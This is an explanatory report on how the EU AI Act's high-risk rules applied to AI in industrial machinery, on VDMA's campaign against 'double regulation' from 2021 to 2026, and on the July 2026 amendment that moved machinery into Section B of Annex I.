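# VDMA and the High-Risk Classification of AI in Machinery under the EU AI Act

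## How the 2024 AI Act classified AI in machinery

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses and defines a class of "high-risk" AI systems, which may go on sale only if they meet a long list of requirements. The Act as adopted in 2024 (the "2024 text") put some AI in industrial machines in that class. Machines already had their own safety law, and how the two laws should fit together was disputed from the start.

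VDMA, the association of German machinery and plant manufacturers, has argued one side of that dispute since 2021. It has about 3,600 member companies, many of them small or medium-sized. It objected that the Act covered machine risks that machinery law already covered, which it calls "double regulation". An amendment of July 2026 moved machinery out of most of the high-risk rules, a year before those rules were due to apply to machines. No manufacturer ever had to comply with the 2024 classification, but it was the subject of the dispute, and the amendment kept much of its structure.

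### How a machine gets its CE marking

Machinery makers have long worked under Directive 2006/42/EC, the Machinery Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. (The original printing has 14 January; VDMA's *Machinery Directive* page gives the corrected date.) Under either law, the manufacturer assesses the machine's risks, designs it to meet essential health and safety requirements, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the marking indicates that the machine meets the requirements and that companies can trade it freely within the internal market.

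For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law, without any outside check before sale. This is usually called self-assessment, and its legal name is "internal production control", or module A.

The essential requirements are broad. For example, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to turn these requirements into detailed technical specifications. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not follow one must show in the technical file that the machine still meets the requirements.

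For certain riskier products, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (a different list from Annex I of the AI Act) determines which manufacturers need one. The notified body may examine a specimen of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify a single unit. Its fees are a heavier burden for small firms, and the Regulation obliges notified bodies to consider these firms' interests when setting fees. Small and medium-sized firms together make up about 98% of the sector, according to the European Parliament and Council.

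| Place in the Machinery Regulation | Examples | Route to the CE marking |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A (6 categories) | Vehicle servicing lifts; cartridge-operated fixing tools; "self-evolving" machine-learning safety functions | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B (19 categories) | Certain circular saws; hand-loaded metal presses; portable chainsaws; devices that detect people | Self-assessment if the maker follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
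| Outside Annex I | All other machinery, including ordinary forklifts | Self-assessment |

### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

The AI Act relied on product law to classify AI in machinery instead of drawing up its own list of dangerous machines. Under Article 6(1), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page, an AI system was high-risk only if it met two conditions.

The safety-component condition is met if the AI system is itself a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or if its provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, intends it to serve as a safety component of such a product. The third-party condition is met if the relevant product law requires a third party to assess that product before sale. It makes no difference whether the AI is supplied inside the machine or separately, for instance as a software update.

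The 2024 AI Act defined "safety component" broadly. Under Article 3(14), a component qualified if it performed a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered people's health and safety or property. The Machinery Regulation defines the term much more narrowly, as a part, possibly software, that a company sells separately, that exists to perform a safety function, and that the machine could run without. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (2025), a set of slides by Gorenflos López, VDMA's policy officer for technical regulation, for a German machine-safety event, shows the two definitions side by side. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the position that only the AI Act's definition matters for Article 6(1).

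That wider definition covers two more kinds of AI. A system that a manufacturer develops and builds into its own machine can be a safety component under the Act even though it would not be one under machinery law. A system with no protective purpose can also be a safety component. The Commission's example is AI that decides where on a field to spray chemicals. The provider may want only to save chemicals, but the system could injure people nearby if it does not take proper account of them.

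Annex I of the Act listed product laws in two sections, which determined how much of the Act applied. Section A contained twelve laws built on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for CE-marked goods. Machinery, which includes forklifts, came first, followed by toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices and others. High-risk AI in these products had to meet the Act's full requirements. Section B contained laws on aviation, rail, ships' equipment, and road and farm vehicles, including tractors. According to the European Commission's summary, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied to AI under those laws. Articles 102 to 109 required the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing detailed rules under the vehicle, aviation and similar laws, so that any duties would reach manufacturers through the law they already followed.

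The list in Annex I was Annex II in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and position papers from the first years of the dispute use that number. The 2024 text named the old Machinery Directive rather than the Machinery Regulation, but the Regulation provides that references to the Directive count as references to itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* page shows the later change, which removed the Directive from Section A and added the Regulation to Section B.

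### Which machines met the third-party condition

Products in Part A of the Machinery Regulation's list clearly met the third-party condition, and machinery outside the list clearly did not. Products in Part B were harder to classify. For example, a chainsaw maker who follows the harmonised standard for chainsaws may self-assess, so on an ordinary reading of Article 6(1) the maker is not required to use a notified body.

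In its draft guidelines, the Commission instead counted Part B products as high-risk along with Part A products, reasoning that a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure does not affect the risk class. Lawmakers had singled out these products for closer scrutiny, and the Commission considered the duty to follow harmonised standards a form of that scrutiny. It cited a recital in the 2025 Toys Safety Regulation that applies the same reasoning to toys, but a recital about toys in a later law is weak evidence of what lawmakers meant for machinery in 2024. Article 43(3) of the AI Act is better support, because it contains a special rule for high-risk products whose makers avoid a notified body by following standards. That rule would never apply if such products could not be high-risk. The Commission's reading is probably right for the 2024 text. It was broader than the one VDMA's members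 had heard eight months earlier, when Gorenflos López traced the overlap between the two laws only through Part A's machine-learning entries.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline set by Article 6(5). The draft is not binding. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, note that the guidelines create no new obligations and only clarify how existing ones apply. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version had not appeared by early December. The passages on machinery are therefore still a draft, and they interpret the law as it stood before the July amendment.

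### What "self-evolving" means

Two of the six entries in Part A concern AI. Entry 5 covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function. Entry 6 covers machines with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately. For these machines, the notified body examines only the AI system, and the manufacturer assesses the rest. A manufacturer who buys a component that a notified body has already assessed needs no second certificate for it.

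The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps adjusting itself on the factory floor would clearly qualify, but it is unclear whether the term also covers a model that its maker trains once, tests and then freezes.

Some of the text suggests that a frozen model does not count as self-evolving. The rules on risk assessment link self-evolving behaviour to hazards that emerge over the machine's life, as its behaviour evolves in the way the maker intended. Recital 55 also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model has stopped learning, but no programmer wrote its decision rules, so it fits only half of the exemption. Recital 54 lists opacity and dependence on data among the reasons these systems need an outside check, and a frozen neural network still has both.

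There is a practical argument for including frozen models too. The Regulation prohibits changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if those changes could lead to a hazardous situation. A safety function that kept changing itself in use would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition, so if frozen models were exempt, entries 5 and 6 might cover almost nothing.

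Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on standards, treats training itself as the evolution and concludes that most machine-learning components in safety roles will probably have to meet the stricter rules. That reading has no official standing. Gorenflos López left the question open. He described fixed software and learning software as two extremes, with all sorts of gradations conceivable between them, and asked whether an official guide might settle the matter. The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6(1) do not address the question.

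A frozen model still counts as AI under the AI Act. The Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptation is optional. The trouble came from the third-party condition in the 2024 text, because the high-risk status of AI built into a machine outside the Machinery Regulation's list could depend on an undefined word in a different law.

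### What high-risk status required

In machinery the provider is as a rule the machine's manufacturer. For a high-risk system the 2024 text required of it:

- a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the AI system (Article 9);
- data governance, including training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 10);
- technical documentation, complete before sale (Article 11);
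- automatic logging of events while the system operates (Article 12);
- instructions clear enough for the user to interpret the output (Article 13);
- a design that lets people oversee the system and step in (Article 14);
- suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- a quality management system for the provider's own organisation (Article 17).

Further duties followed from these, among them keeping the documents and logs, correcting faults and cooperating with authorities.

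Machinery makers already had a risk assessment and a technical file, so the lawmakers included several provisions to keep them from doing the same work twice. Article 8(2) let the provider of a product under a Section A law include the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the files and procedures that the product law already required. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) allowed similar combinations for risk management and quality management. Article 8(2) left every requirement of both laws in force, however, so a company still had to produce whatever the AI Act required beyond machinery law. The European Commission went further than these provisions when it concluded that a company could satisfy both laws within one compliance framework and so avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts".

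Under Article 43(3), a manufacturer followed the assessment procedure in the product law, which also covered the AI requirements of Articles 8 to 15, with no separate AI certificate. Where a notified body took part, it could assess both the machine and the AI, provided that the authorities had checked its independence and its competence in AI.

The same paragraph limited self-assessment. If the product law let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards, as the Machinery Regulation does for Part B, the manufacturer could do so only by also applying harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the AI requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the AI standards in April and August 2025 and that the first one came out only in October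 2026. That standard covers quality management under Article 17, which is not one of the requirements the opt-out depends on. Gorenflos López had warned in September 2025 that most of the standards then due in the second half of 2026 would probably slip by at least another year. Without the AI standards, a maker of metal presses who added an AI safety component would have needed a notified body even after fully following the press standard.

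### A forklift with two AI systems

A warehouse forklift might have two AI systems, each trained once and then frozen. One uses camera images to recognise people in the forklift's path and triggers the emergency brake. The other uses vibration data to predict when a bearing will wear out.

The braking system is a safety component under any interpretation. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page describes a similar case, in which a vision system detects a person in a robot's working area and triggers a safe stop. It is less clear whether the braking system meets the third-party condition, because the Machinery Regulation's list does not include forklifts and the answer depends on who sells the system.

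If a supplier sells the detector as a separate device, it is a product in its own right and falls under entry 15 of Part B, which covers protective devices that detect people. On the Commission's reading, it was high-risk whether or not its model was frozen. If it also counted as self-evolving, it moved to Part A and the supplier had to use a notified body.

If the forklift maker instead develops the same detector and builds it in, entry 15 would not seem to apply, because machinery law reserves the term "safety component" for parts sold separately. That leaves only entry 6, which covers built-in self-evolving systems. If a frozen model counts as self-evolving, a notified body examines the braking system and the AI Act's full requirements apply. The maker would have had to show, for instance, that its training images included people crouching or half hidden behind a rack, and to keep logs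 of the system's operation, though it could have put all of this in the forklift's existing technical file. If a frozen model does not count, the maker self-assesses the whole truck and the braking AI is not high-risk, even though it does the same job as the supplier's device.

The wear predictor would not normally meet the safety-component condition, since its purpose is to plan maintenance and avoid downtime. But the European Commission counts detecting wear as a safety function when the part is safety-related or its failure may hurt someone. A worn bearing in a cooling fan stops the truck, while one in the steering axle could send it into a rack or a person. If the maker offers the predictor as protection against a steering failure, it is a safety component. A predictor offered only for maintenance planning may still be one if a missed warning would endanger people, though the Commission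 wants that danger to be more than theoretical.

Even then, the third-party condition must still be met. The forklift is not on the list, and entry 6 covers only built-in systems that ensure a safety function. A predictor that only schedules maintenance does not ensure one, so under the 2024 text none of the high-risk duties would have applied to the forklift maker.

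## VDMA's case against double regulation, 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with a new Machinery Regulation. VDMA responded in *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz* ("Proposal for an EU AI law"), a short factsheet dated 1 September 2021.

VDMA supported a single EU legal framework for AI, on the grounds that uniform rules protect fundamental rights and make Europe a better place to develop AI. It also endorsed some of the proposal's principles, including good data management and appropriate transparency. But it objected to the high-risk label for machinery AI, which it called "überzogen" (excessive), and warned of extra work for manufacturers whose machines the Machinery Directive already covered.

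VDMA also objected to how the AI proposal classified risk. Under machinery law, the manufacturer analyses the risks of each machine. The AI proposal instead fixed the risk class in advance and imposed the same duties on every system in that class, whether the AI was a worker's only protection from a blade or one of several safeguards. VDMA considered this rigid and inefficient. It expected lawmakers to over-regulate many applications, especially those that other laws already covered, and thought the proposal contained too many detailed rules for a law meant to suit every sector.

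The factsheet simplified the proposal by describing AI in the safety components of machines as high-risk without mentioning the third-party condition of Article 6(1). This made little difference at the time, because the Commission's machinery proposal required a notified body for any AI that ensured a safety function. Slides from EUROSHNET (2022), a European conference on workplace safety, show that this rule applied to both separate and built-in systems. An AI system with a safety function would therefore have met both conditions almost automatically, and industry had reason to press for changes to both proposals at once.

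### The robotics associations' warning

VDMA's robotics branch took a harder line three months later. On 8 December 2021, VDMA Robotics + Automation issued a joint press release with the International Federation of Robotics, EUnited Robotics and the start-up accelerator REInvest Robotics. In the release, carried by the Italian news agency ANSA (2021), the four organisations warned that the two proposals would cause "severe damage" to small businesses, robotics companies and innovation in Europe. Their main complaint was mandatory third-party certification, which Patrick Schwarzkopf, managing director of VDMA Robotics + Automation, said would discourage the use of AI and slow innovation.

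The four organisations wanted lawmakers to limit the AI Act to "essential human rights risks" and to rely on manufacturers' own declarations of conformity under both laws. They also asked for better enforcement of the existing Machinery Directive and for work on a global framework. That limit would have removed the physical safety of machines from the AI Act, a much larger change than VDMA had sought in September, when it asked for a slimmer law.

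Milton Guerry, president of the International Federation of Robotics, had already written that autumn, in the federation's *The global robotics industry looks at the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that lawmakers overestimated the role of "unpredictable AI" in industry. Esben Hallundbæk Østergaard, the head of REInvest Robotics and founder of the robot maker Universal Robots, gave a more technical argument in Robotics 24/7's *Robotics Leaders Ask Policymakers to Reconsider EU AI Act*. He said that safety-rated systems need predictable behaviour or a known failure rate, "and you can't do that with deep learning or neural networks". If he was right, existing safety practice already kept such systems out of safety functions, and a second law would add little. But manufacturers who wanted to use neural networks for safety would then need a new way to show that the networks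 were safe, and Østergaard did not offer one.

The press release doesn't estimate how many products would need certification or what certification would cost. The four voices were less independent than they appeared, since Schwarzkopf was also a director of EUnited Robotics.

### Duplicated requirements

VDMA mainly argued that machinery law already dealt with the risks the AI Act addressed. The factsheet was too short to compare the two laws article by article. Orgalim (2022), the federation of Europe's technology industries, came closer in its proposed amendments dated 9 March 2022.

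Orgalim pointed out that machines with AI were already on the market and that manufacturers assessed the AI as part of the Machinery Directive's risk analysis. It argued that the Directive's essential requirements already covered the risks that Articles 9 to 15 of the AI proposal were meant to address. It thought the term "high-risk" made no sense for a machine on sale, because product law allows a machine onto the market only once its maker has eliminated the risks or reduced them as far as the state of the art permits. It added that AI could make a machine safer, for instance by keeping the operator out of the danger zone.

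Orgalim therefore proposed to narrow Article 6(1). AI in a product would be high-risk only if it was the product's sole safety component, its behaviour evolved, and the product needed a third-party assessment. AI that only made recommendations or predictions and left the decision to a person would be exempt. Under these amendments, an AI system that brakes a forklift when it detects a person would not have been high-risk if its model no longer changed, or if a laser scanner could also stop the forklift.

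This part of the case holds only if broad safety requirements, written for machines in general, are enough to control the ways AI fails. Orgalim also objected to duties that manufacturers considered unworkable. It opposed a rule that training data be "free of errors and complete", because nobody can prove that of a data set. It wanted human oversight only where the product's own risk analysis called for it, since the main uses of AI in industry and farming involve driverless machines. These may be good objections, but they don't show double regulation, because machinery makers never had these duties before.

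### Duplicated assessment

A manufacturer subject to two laws might also have to prove compliance twice. In 2021 VDMA referred only to additional effort, while its allies made more specific demands. FEM, the European federation of manufacturers of forklifts and other materials-handling equipment, wanted a single declaration of conformity for the final product. FEM would have preferred no AI law for industry, but accepted one to stop member states from passing conflicting laws.

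On 30 September 2022, twelve European associations made a broader appeal, which MedTech Europe announced in *The AI Act needs to go hand in hand with sectoral legislation* (2022). They accepted the New Legislative Framework as the means of complying with the AI Act, but asked lawmakers to align the Act's requirements closely with those in product law. The signatories included Orgalim, EUnited and CECIMO, the European machine tool association, but not VDMA. Five days later, CECIMO (2022) published its own paper on the "additional burdens" it expected for machine tool makers.

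The Commission's 2021 proposal already required makers of products such as machines to follow the assessment procedure in the product law, with one technical file and one declaration covering both that law and the AI Act. The fear of two separate procedures therefore had little basis. The associations had a better case on risk management and quality management, where the proposal gave machinery makers no comparable way to build the new duties into their existing systems.

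### Notified bodies and self-assessment

VDMA Robotics + Automation argued that too many products would need a notified body. Other associations made the further argument that there would not be enough qualified bodies to do the work. MedTech Europe's chief executive, Serge Bernasconi, called notified bodies the "biggest bottleneck" in medical device law, but far more products need an outside assessment in that sector than in machinery.

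ZVEI (2023), the German electrical and digital industry association, applied the argument to AI more generally in a paper dated 14 June 2023, the day the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position. It reported a severe shortage of AI specialists and said that national accreditation bodies, which check the competence of testing organisations, were struggling to build expertise. It expected a short transition period to cause delays and asked for at least 36 months.

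The more products were high-risk, the worse a shortage would be. According to ZVEI, the Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk, while a March 2023 study by the appliedAI initiative put the share at 18% of the applications it examined, with another 40% unclear. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for machinery, so they are weak evidence of how many machinery makers would have had to wait for a notified body. The 40% figure better supports ZVEI's other complaint, that many companies could not tell whether the rules applied to them.

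The loss of self-assessment was a more concrete worry, and it came mainly from the machinery proposal. Under the Machinery Directive, makers of listed machines could assess their own products if they fully followed harmonised standards. The Commission wanted to abolish that option for the whole list. Eighteen European trade associations, among them FEM, Orgalim and BusinessEurope, rejected mandatory third-party assessment in a joint statement, and VDMA's robotics branch opposed it in both laws. Their premise was that an outside check adds little safety when a manufacturer already follows a recognised standard. This argument depends on a suitable standard existing, and ZVEI asked for the AI standards to be listed in the Official Journal by the date the Act began to apply, so that manufacturers could use them for self-assessment.

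ZVEI differed from the robotics associations on how to narrow the rules. It supported the risk-based approach and the close link to product law, and did not ask to confine the Act to human rights. It wanted a product to count as high-risk only if the AI directly influenced the safety-relevant parts that made third-party assessment necessary. Under this test, a machine that a notified body had to assess because of its blade would not become high-risk because of AI elsewhere in the machine.

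### The burden on small firms

The argument about small firms appears in all these papers, and VDMA made it in its own name. More than 80% of its members are small or medium-sized, according to VDMA's *Ein vertrauenswürdiges, fein abgestimmtes System* (2025). In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, first filed on 27 June 2024, VDMA warns that the Act could unsettle smaller companies in particular and hold back AI in applications with less potential to scale.

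Compliance weighs more heavily on companies that sell few machines because much of its cost is fixed. A quality management system or a documented set of test data costs roughly the same for ten machines as for ten thousand, and many machinery makers build in small series. The premise is plausible and was shared by Orgalim, which listed logging, data governance, and risk and quality management as heavy burdens for small firms. But neither VDMA in its factsheet nor Orgalim in its amendments gave a figure for the cost. VDMA also reported in the factsheet that 42% of machinery makers wanted to hire people for AI work, which shows interest in AI but not how much regulation would reduce it.

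### VDMA's support for the compromise

By late 2023 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text, and a dispute over general-purpose models such as GPT-4 threatened to prevent an agreement. VDMA's managing director, Thilo Brodtmann, urged them to pass the law. His statement appears in Leuze Verlag's *Artificial intelligence law is needed*, on a page dated January 2020, which cannot be correct because it predates the negotiations.

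Brodtmann said the law was far from perfect and should have been technology-neutral rather than singling out AI. He still considered it "an acceptable compromise" and doubted that more negotiation, or a new proposal after the 2024 European elections, would produce anything better. Failure to agree would prolong the uncertainty for companies. He proposed leaving general-purpose models out of the law and relying on a code of conduct if the institutions could not agree on them. He also asked for longer transition periods for his own industry.

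VDMA still had its objections, but it now preferred an imperfect law to none. Its campaign is therefore hard to read as an attempt to block the AI Act. This preference also suggests that VDMA did not then consider the treatment of machinery bad enough to justify starting again.

The European Parliament approved the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), on 13 March 2024. Orgalim's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), published the same day, supported the law's aims but warned that compliance would be especially demanding for small and mid-sized manufacturers. VDMA turned to helping its members comply. It produced questions and answers on the Act with the law firm FPS, now in their second edition according to VDMA's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

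### The 2024 outcome, demand by demand

| Demand from VDMA or its robotics branch | What the law provided in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One EU framework for AI | A regulation that applies directly in every member state | Won |
| No high-risk label for AI that machinery law already covers | Machinery stayed in Section A, so the full requirements applied to high-risk AI in machines | Lost |
| Case-by-case risk analysis instead of fixed classes | Article 6(1) fixed the class; manufacturers analysed individual risks only within it | Lost |
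| An AI Act limited to human rights risks | The Act also covered health and safety | Lost |
| Less extra work where machinery law applies | Combined documentation and one assessment procedure, but no fewer requirements | Partly won |
| Self-assessment under both laws | Available for most machines, but uncertain for listed ones with AI safety components | Partly won, partly unclear |
| A longer transition | 36 months for AI in products, against 24 for most of the Act | Won |

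VDMA lost on its main point. Combined files and a single procedure saved some paperwork, but much of that saving was already in the Commission's first draft. The main gain during the negotiations was permission to integrate the Act's risk and quality management duties into existing systems.

Orgalim's more detailed amendments had mixed success. The final text required training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", wording that the Council had already drafted by January 2022. The Act included an exemption for AI that merely assists a human decision, but only for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, not for AI in products. Orgalim and FEM had both opposed the Commission's power to write substitute specifications where standards were missing, but the Commission kept it.

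Machinery makers benefited most from a change in the Machinery Regulation of 2023. Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* reported that Parliament's internal market committee had moved in 2022 towards rules for AI with "self-determining and evolving behaviour". The final Regulation required a notified body for AI only for "self-evolving" safety functions, and restored self-assessment through harmonised standards for most of the other listed products. Because the AI Act took its third-party condition from product law, the shorter list of products needing a notified body also reduced the number of machines with high-risk AI, without changing the AI Act.

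How far it reduced them depended on the unsettled meaning of "self-evolving" and the unclear status of products in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's list. In June 2025, ten months after the Act entered into force, ZVEI (2025) called the ambiguities in Article 6(1) and Section A particularly serious for its industry.

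## How the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the full high-risk rules

According to its lobby register entry, VDMA sent members of the German parliament a six-page paper on the AI Act on 13 March 2025, a year after the European Parliament approved the Act. In a comment on the EU's AI action plan, VDMA warned that small-scale regulation must not stand in the way of industrial AI. Another VDMA position paper, reported on by Metrology News, called for an "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act.

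Other German associations pressed for simpler rules. In June 2025, ZVEI demanded sector-specific rules for industrial AI, citing the two conflicting definitions of "safety component". A month later, ZVEI's *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (2025) ("Unleash the potential of industrial AI, reduce double regulation") argued that product safety law and the new Product Liability Directive already covered the use of AI in various areas. That same month, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) published its proposals for the Commission's planned simplification of digital law. *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook* (2025) warned that the EU had fallen behind the United States and China in productivity and innovation.

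### The Commission's proposal and Parliament's rewrite

The Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025 in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The law firm Linklaters considered the original proposals for the AI Act modest. The proposals' title named only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety regulation as laws to amend, so the Commission had not planned to add anything to the Machinery Regulation.

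Some governments wanted to keep the amendment small. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 member states on a February 2026 draft. Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective. Finland opposed additions that could delay the amendment, because the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026.

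The European Parliament went much further in the negotiating position it adopted on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by a Portuguese technology institute, explains that Amendment 44 would have deleted Section A of Annex I and moved every law in it to Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply. The move would have covered machinery, along with toys, lifts, medical devices and the other products in Section A.

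According to ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), 48 trade associations backed this merger of the two sections. ZVEI argued that the AI requirements would survive and reach manufacturers through product law. It pointed out that Section B already contained one law built on the EU's common template for CE-marked goods, the law on ships' equipment, and that the Commission itself had proposed moving medical devices to Section B. ZVEI's claim that manufacturers needed two separate conformity assessments was weaker, because the 2024 text provided for a combined one. ZVEI acknowledged this later in the document, but objected that many notified bodies were not yet approved to carry out the combined procedure.

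German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also called for regulatory relief for industrial AI. During the negotiations, Hartmut Rauen, deputy executive director of VDMA, welcomed Merz's call and Parliament's initiative. He described the omnibus as the last chance to prevent double regulation of AI in machinery. He argued that lawmakers could simplify the rules without creating loopholes because machine safety law already covered the use of AI.

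### VDMA's position paper of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 VDMA sent a four-page paper to the German labour and economic affairs ministries. The paper responded to a compromise from the Council presidency, the government that chairs the member states' talks. The presidency had offered smaller changes in place of Parliament's merger.

VDMA insisted that "at least" the Machinery Regulation had to move to Section B, and called a merger of the two sections the most elegant solution. It had objected to the original provisions since 2021, but it recommended keeping the 2024 text if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a halfway solution might cause even more confusion.

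The paper also set out what VDMA wanted if machinery stayed in Section A. The presidency had proposed letting the Commission use implementing acts to waive individual AI Act duties where product law already contained similar ones. VDMA objected that the Council would have very little power to stop these acts. It preferred delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block.

VDMA thought a rule that needed no further legislation would be even better. It modelled this rule on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation, under which the Regulation does not apply to risks covered by more specific EU law. VDMA's version, for Article 8(3) of the AI Act, would have disapplied the Act to the extent that more specific product law covered the risks addressed by Articles 9 to 15. The rule would have taken effect at once, but each manufacturer would have had to judge whether a broad machine-safety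 requirement "covered" a risk such as poor training data. Industry and its critics disagree on that question, so the rule would probably have moved the dispute to market surveillance authorities and courts.

VDMA supported narrowing the definition of "safety component" and bringing it closer to machinery law. It proposed adding that the component must be unnecessary for the product to function, or replaceable by a normal component. A forklift can drive without a pedestrian detector, so the detector would still have qualified. The AI that steers a driverless forklift would have been harder to classify, because the forklift cannot work without it, but VDMA did not propose changing the second half of the definition, which covers any component whose failure endangers people.

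VDMA welcomed the presidency's assurance that a high-risk label would not take away a manufacturer's choice of conformity assessment procedure. It also wanted manufacturers to be able to rely on "other recognised means" if they had not applied harmonised standards for the AI requirements. This option would have mattered because those standards were badly delayed.

Finally, VDMA opposed new wording on changes to the essential health and safety requirements. It referred lawmakers to Article 8 and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation for proper requirements of that kind.

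### The agreement of 7 May 2026

Negotiations between Parliament and the Council broke down in late April. Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, report that the two sides could not agree on high-risk AI in products that already had their own safety laws. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the next round ended with a deal early on 7 May. Machinery would move to Section B, and the other laws in Section A would stay there.

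The Commission had proposed the move for medical devices, but the deal granted it only to machinery. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the "machinery breakthrough" but complained that medical technology had been left behind. *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), from the German digital association Bitkom, was similarly mixed. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that industry associations had wanted more changes for industrial AI, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection.

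The deal matched the minimum VDMA had set in April, but it is hard to say how much VDMA contributed. Parliament had voted for a broader move four weeks before the April paper reached the ministries, dozens of associations supported that vote, and Germany's chancellor was pressing for relief. The paper may have made the German position in the Council firmer during the last two weeks, though that is a guess.

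On 16 June the European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Votes against had barely risen since March, but there were more than seven times as many abstentions. The text replaced Parliament's March amendments, and its title added the Machinery Regulation to the laws to be amended (European Parliament, 2026). The Council agreed on 29 June. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

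### Which parts of the AI Act still apply to machines

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removes machinery from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, the provisions that now apply to high-risk AI in Section B products are Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. The new Article 60a lets member states allow manufacturers to test such AI in real-world conditions. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, will apply only once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

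Because Article 6(1) is on that list, an AI system that meets its two conditions is still high-risk. Table.Media reported that AI under the Machinery Regulation would no longer automatically be high-risk, but the enacted text does not provide for that. The amendment changed the consequences of being high-risk. If the braking AI in a forklift is high-risk, the AI Act no longer directly obliges the truck's maker to check the training data or keep logs. Any such duty has to come from machinery law. The fines in Article 99 do not apply either, since that article is not on the list.

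This relief covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). If the same forklift had an AI system that rated the driver's performance, that system would fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the full requirements would apply to it from 2 December 2027.

The high-risk label will also determine which machines must meet the new requirements in machinery law, so the old uncertainties about Article 6(1) still matter. The amendment does not define "self-evolving", and the forklift maker still cannot be sure whether a frozen braking model counts as self-evolving.

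The amendment partly clarifies how to classify AI in the products in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's list, whose makers can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. In recital 20, lawmakers explained that a manufacturer keeps this option even when the product contains high-risk AI. This implies that products with such an option can contain high-risk AI, which is how the Commission read Article 6(1) in its draft guidelines. The recital refers to Section A, so it supports that reading for machinery only by analogy.

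### The new requirements in machinery law

Lawmakers attached a condition to the move. A new passage in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts adding AI requirements to Annex III, the Regulation's list of essential health and safety requirements. These must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant requirements from:

- Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and accuracy;
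- Article 17, on quality management;
- Article 19, on keeping logs;
- Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

In recital 42, the European Union's lawmakers explained that they chose this arrangement because the two laws "might lead to overlaps", but they still wanted protection against AI risks in machinery to remain consistent with the AI Act.

Machinery moved from Section A to Section B under a stricter condition than the one for other products there. The Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 "into account" when it writes detailed rules for aviation, but it must ensure that the new rules for machinery reflect those articles and four others.

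The Commission still has some room for judgement, because it has to reflect only the "relevant" requirements. It also faces a drafting problem, because Annex III contains rules for the design and construction of machines, while quality management and incident reporting are duties of a company. The list leaves out Article 26, which covers the duties of businesses that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

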